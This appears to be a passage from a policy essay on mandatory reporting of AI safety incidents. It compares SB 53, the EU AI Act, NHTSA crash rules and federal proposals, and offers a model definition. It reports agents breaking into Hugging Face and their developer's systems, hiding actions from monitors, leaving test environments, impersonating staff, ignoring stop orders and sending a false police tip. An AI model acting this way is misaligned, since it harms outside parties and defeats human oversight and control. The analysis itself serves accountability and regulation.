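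In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading comparison on purpose. Their suspicion is reasonable because Tesla could have used another comparison, but that doesn't prove intent. Tesla's published figures aren't reports under the Standing General Order, so it can count back five seconds on its website and still comply with the 30-second rule in its reports to NHTSA.

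The senators' more useful complaint is that NHTSA can't easily check companies' safety claims, because the order doesn't collect mileage or the number of cars on the road. They want companies to report both, as well as road types and the methods behind any safety claims they make publicly. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. That is a fair description, but mileage would also help the agency notice missing reports. If a company's mileage doubles and its crash reports don't increase, either its cars have become much safer or the agency isn't hearing about some crashes.

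The letter also asks why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. That overstates the problem, since a company can keep only a few items confidential. But one of them is the narrative, and without it an outside researcher often can't tell whether a company has described a crash correctly. NHTSA itself can read the full narrative.

### Audits and access to logs

An audit can answer questions that comparing totals can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such an audit as rigorous verification by an outside party with deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive reliance on non-public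 information.

Access to logs doesn't help an auditor much if they sample the logs at random. Suppose a developer ran a million agent sessions last year, and an auditor checks 300 at random and finds no unreported incidents. The auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of sessions contained one, so there could still be nearly 10,000 such sessions. It makes more sense to start with the sessions that the developer's monitors flagged, the alerts that staff dismissed and the runs whose labels changed afterwards.

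An auditor also has to know which records exist. Former Tesla employees told Reuters about a team, informally called the "trauma team", that reviewed video of near misses with pedestrians. Tesla restricted access to the clips, and Reuters did not see them. An auditor who asked only for crash records would not find out how often the software had almost hit someone.

### What METR agreed not to examine

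METR's investigation at OpenAI shows that a company can voluntarily reveal a lot and still keep some things out of view. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July 2026. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the software that agents later used for their message board, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. But these dates excluded the agents' message boards in May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

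The two sides also agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. They agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigation therefore couldn't establish when OpenAI knew enough to owe anyone a report, which a regulator would need to know to prove that a report was late.

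For their first two visits, METR's investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 from a broader search, some of which they already had, and they revised their report substantially as a result. A regulator should therefore choose the search terms itself or, better, search the records directly, which METR could not do.

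OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, except for the broad terms of the investigation. METR says it marked any important redactions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the incident, and the scope of that investigation doesn't depend on an agreement with OpenAI.

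For future incidents, GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules requiring developers to keep specified data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the worst ones, ideally by independent researchers.

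*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. According to the report, California still needs better ways to evaluate AI systems, enough information about serious incidents and a method for deciding which reports need attention first.

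So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. It doesn't require outside audits, though the vetoed bill that preceded it would have required them every year. The Institute for Law & AI says that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

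### What employees can report

An employee may know that managers discussed an incident and decided not to report it. California law bars a developer from retaliating against any employee who tells a government agency about a missing incident report. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

SB 53 gives further protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. According to the text on FindLaw, the law also bars contracts that would prevent them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person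 who used it and inform the board every quarter.

These protections have serious gaps. They don't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models for dangerous behaviour. It is also unclear how many employees count as "covered". The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, though an employee can also sue for damages.

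The narrow incident definition weakens the protections further. A state official said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, so an engineer who reported a similar one would have to explain why it was reasonable to think the law covered it. METR's later findings about falsified records would support the engineer's argument, but few engineers will want to risk their jobs on it.

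### California's first annual summary

The first summary from California's Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official list of due dates, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The summary should give outsiders their first official sign of whether developers are reporting anything. It may also describe the general kinds of incident reported. But the office must combine and anonymise the information, so CalMatters (2025) expects the summary won't reveal which models pose a threat. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

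The summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, the office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The summary could therefore omit an incident that a member of the public reported but the developer did not. Lawmakers may learn more than outsiders, because the office can send them individual reports.

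*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the attorney general to publish a separate summary of covered employees' reports, also starting on 1 January 2027. If this summary describes several complaints about unreported incidents while the other lists almost no incidents, legislators should ask why. But both summaries are anonymous, so readers may not be able to tell whether they concern the same events.

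A summary with no incidents wouldn't show whether developers were complying. The legislature could make the next summary more informative by requiring it to include the number of reports in each category, the usual delay between discovering an incident and reporting it, and the number of public reports that the office received but did not review.

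## A redrafted definition, tested against attempts to escape it

California's first summary can include only what SB 53's definition covers. Since the summer, several groups have tried to widen that definition, including OpenAI, which supported the law only after the governor signed it. On 21 August 2026, the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

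The word "could" is an improvement because the duty would no longer depend on harm. But this wording might not cover an agent that broke into a server and wiped it without putting anything confidential at risk, or agents that break into the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did in early July. The request is also mainly about monitoring, so the legislature would still have to make the results reportable.

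Some critics think OpenAI stands to gain. Darren Kimura runs AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, he argues that the extra costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and could protect established companies from competition. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

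The objection is weak for reporting. NHTSA values the staff time for one crash report at about $253, which any company that can train a frontier model can afford. The objection is reasonable for monitoring and security, which OpenAI says take substantial engineering work and computing power.

OpenAI made its request when California's legislative session was almost over. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But agencies can't change a definition set by statute, so widening the definition of "critical safety incident" will probably take another bill.

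Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI. Their proposal would require a report for any deception or loss of control, and also for information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. If a detailed report would get in the way of stopping an incident, the company could send a simple notice first.

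"Unexpected" would be the easiest of these words to game, since a company could publish a long list of things its models might do and then claim it had expected any of them. A failed safeguard is easier to check because the safeguard existed before the incident.

Wider triggers help only if officials can find the serious cases among the reports, a triage problem that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues raise. A two-tier definition would do part of that triage in advance.

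### Federal proposals

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). On 25 June, three weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to change this. It would give frontier AI developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, which would tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

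The bill would cover attempts to get round controls, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down, with fines of up to $2 million, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). Its scope is wider than that of any of the three state laws. However, the department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers, who know which thresholds they could stay below. Moran's office says consultation would keep the rules technically realistic and avoid unnecessary burdens.

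Senators were also negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A bill passed without an incident definition could remove the state definitions and put nothing in their place.

Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have already written a voluntary definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on its task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent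 risk of a control incident.

A company could still argue about "significant" and "uninstructed". In October an evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Nobody had told them to do that, but a lawyer could say they were following instructions.

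This wording could matter in California too. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. In October the White House's AI task force put a defence official in charge of designing a federal reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). California should check what the federal definition covers before it accepts any substitute.

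For cars, NHTSA plans to turn the Standing General Order into a regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA kept its current definitions and said most of the requested changes went beyond a renewal. The rulemaking will give carmakers another chance to ask for a five-second window and an end to Level 2 reports, and safety researchers a chance to ask for more data. NHTSA warns that changing the window could make new reports hard to compare with old ones, and anyone redrafting a definition should plan for that.

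### A model definition

Britain has no incident definition to amend. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The following text could be a starting point there. California's legislature should add the text to SB 53's categories instead of replacing them, because it doesn't cover people who steal a model's weights.

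> A developer must notify the authority within 72 hours after it, or anyone working for it, receives information, verified or not, that its AI system may have (a) entered or altered another party's computer system without prior permission; (b) left a test environment, or got past another barrier or monitor; or (c) through an action or output, contributed to an injury needing medical care or losses above $100,000. One notice may cover connected events if the developer updates it monthly. The developer must report fully when the authority asks, and within 15 days of receiving information that the event, together with connected events in any 12 months, may have contributed to a death, hospital treatment, an emergency service stopping or losses above $1 million. These duties apply regardless of labels, release status or human approval. AI systems that use one another's outputs count as one system.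 A system's lasting effects count as its actions until someone able to prevent the harm knowingly takes over. If logs are missing, the authority presumes the system acted.

Each phrase is there to close a particular escape.

| Words in the model text | Escape they close |
|---|---|
| "anyone working for it" | Leaving the facts with a contractor or a junior engineer |
| "verified or not" | Postponing the finding until a committee meets |
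| "may have" | Choosing the lowest estimate, or waiting for proof of cause |
| "permission given beforehand" | Paying the victim to approve the intrusion afterwards |
| "left a test environment" | Treating everything a model does during a test as part of the test |
| "another barrier or monitor" | Staying silent because the model harmed nobody outside the company |
| "losses above $100,000" | Estimating a loss at $950,000 and sending nothing |
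| "when the authority asks" | Keeping an important incident in the lower tier |
| "connected events in any 12 months" | Splitting one large loss into many small ones |
| "Labels, release status and human approval" | Calling the model "research", or blaming whoever clicked "approve" |
| "count as one" | Dividing the work until no supplier's part looks material |
| "knowingly takes over" | Handing control to a person just before the harm |
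| "If logs are missing" | Deleting the evidence |

The rule also needs the earlier test for connected events (a shared specific cause, method or objective), a minimum period for keeping logs, and the anti-avoidance clause to cover unforeseen tricks.

### Ten test cases

The cases in the table are invented. Each involves a frontier model sold in California and Europe, and the European column applies Article 55. "Arguable" means an honest lawyer could advise either way.

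| Case | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent running a factory's valves hands control to a technician five seconds before a spill, and the technician goes to hospital with serious burns | Arguable: the developer can say the technician had control | Yes | Full report |
| An agent that has slipped its controls hacks 30 companies and takes $45,000 from each | No: no injury, and far less than $1 billion | Arguable: $1.35 million in total, but little per victim | Notice after the first theft; full report after the 23rd |
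| An agent corrupts a shop chain's stock records. The loss is between $700,000 and $1.4 million, and the developer records $700,000 | No | Arguable: the harm to property must be "serious" | Full report |
| A developer adds "also tests for deception" to the plan for ordinary coding work, and the model hides its actions from a monitor | Probably not: the developer can cite the test exception and dispute the increase in risk | No | Notice |
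| A developer's contractor hires a testing firm. The model breaks into a university's server and copies student records, and only the testing firm knows | No | Arguable: possible breach of privacy rights | Notice |
| A model ignores an order to stop a robot, which crushes a worker's hand. The developer takes six weeks to call this a loss of control | Yes, but perhaps 57 days after the injury | Yes, but the developer may dispute when it became aware | Notice within 72 hours of the first complaint, then a full report |
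| An emergency phone line fails for three hours. An agent had access to its settings, but the developer has deleted the logs | No | Doubtful: the disruption must also be irreversible | Full report |
| A model leaves a sealed test environment, reads public web pages for an hour and stops | Probably not | No | Notice |
| A chatbot gives 400 people the wrong opening hours for a shop | No | No | No report |
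| A customer's agent with ordinary web access sends the police a false tip | No | No, unless it leads to a listed harm | No report, though one would be useful |

SB 53 clearly requires a report in one of the ten cases, the EU AI Act in two and the model text in eight. These totals overstate the model text's advantage, because most of the cases test loopholes it was written to close.

The European results are also less settled than the Californian ones. According to Fischer and Presta, European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. They also report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation.

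Real incidents are a fairer test. Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI discovered the intrusion into Australia's health-statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. The model text would have required OpenAI to notify the authority within 72 hours, but not to tell Australia, so a drafter should add a separate duty to warn victims.

Hoefer reports that between May and August, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Nobody was hurt, and the department said its systems were never compromised. The redrafted definition would apply because the model left its practice environment, and one notice could cover all 20 applications.

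The break-in at Hugging Face would also have required a notice. It would have required a full report only if connected losses might have passed $1 million or the authority had asked for one, as any competent authority would have.

### What the model text would cost

*AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September, AI companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. Suppose 15 developers have a combined 30,000 reportable episodes a year, and each notice covers 20 connected episodes on average. The hours per document are also assumptions, though two hours for a notice matches NHTSA's estimate for a crash report.

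| Work | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Updates | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Full reports | 75 | 40 | 3,000 |
| **Total** | | | **7,500** |

That is about 39% of the 19,208 hours NHTSA expects crash reporting to take. The work would cost about $950,000 a year, or $63,000 per developer, at NHTSA's average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, though AI engineers and their lawyers probably cost more. The authority would receive about six notices per working day and three full reports every two weeks.

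Two hours may be too little for a notice about an intrusion. NHTSA's estimate for a crash report includes only 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. If each notice took ten hours, the total would rise to 19,500 hours, about the same as for crash reporting.

The result depends more on whether connected events can share a notice. If every episode needed its own notice, notices alone would take 60,000 hours, more than three times NHTSA's total, and officials would have 120 notices to read each working day.

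Finding the incidents could take far longer than reporting them. A developer whose monitoring software flags 1,000 sessions a day would spend about 12,200 hours a year checking them at two minutes each. The total for 15 such developers would be more than nine times NHTSA's figure.

Careful developers already check many of their alerts, so only part of this work would be extra. The best version of Kimura's objection is that the extra work would fall on the companies with the least monitoring. An authority could let software sort the alerts first if people regularly checked a sample of those it dismissed.

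### What it misses and what it wrongly covers

The false police tip in the table resembles a real case. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. The redrafted text would cover the tip if the model had left a test environment to send it. It might not cover the tip if the developer had given the model open access to the web, because the model might have had no barrier to get past. Even if the text applied, the 72-hour reporting period would start only when the company received the information, so a developer that monitors its agents badly could still report months late.

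The model text would also fail to cover the Trajectory Labs incident if the firm was working for itself and never told the models' developers. The legislature could extend the duty to evaluation firms, though it would burden small firms more.

Freely downloadable models are a bigger gap. Matias and Zhang cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. The developer of such a model can't see what every copy does and may have no link to the person running it. Reports from victims and independent researchers would help more here than another duty on developers.

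The definition also excludes dangerous abilities that a model shows in a test without leaving the test or harming anyone. For example, a model might give expert instructions for making a biological weapon because its testers asked for them. Such abilities matter to governments, but they belong in a report on the test results, where the developer can also explain how it tested the model.

For intrusions that nobody can trace to a developer, more reliable agent attribution, as GovAI recommends, would help more than any rewording of the definition.

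The redrafted definition also covers events barely worth reporting. For example, if an engineer mistypes a folder's permissions and an agent reads a harmless file it should not have been able to open, the agent has arguably got past a barrier. The developer could report such cases as a monthly count instead of in separate notices.

The definition would also require a notice when a criminal tells an agent to hack a shop, even though the agent did what its user wanted. NIST, NSA and CISA avoid this by excluding actions that an operator or attacker directs. Copying that exclusion would be risky because it might also cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out after OpenAI had told them to hack. A narrower exclusion could cover only cases where a customer explicitly asks for the intrusion that follows, and the developer could report monthly totals of those cases.

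The presumption about missing logs can be unfair too. If a storm causes a power cut that takes down an emergency phone line and wipes out the agent's logs, the developer may have to send a full report about an outage its agent didn't cause. A drafter could let the developer rebut the presumption with outside evidence, such as the electricity company's records.
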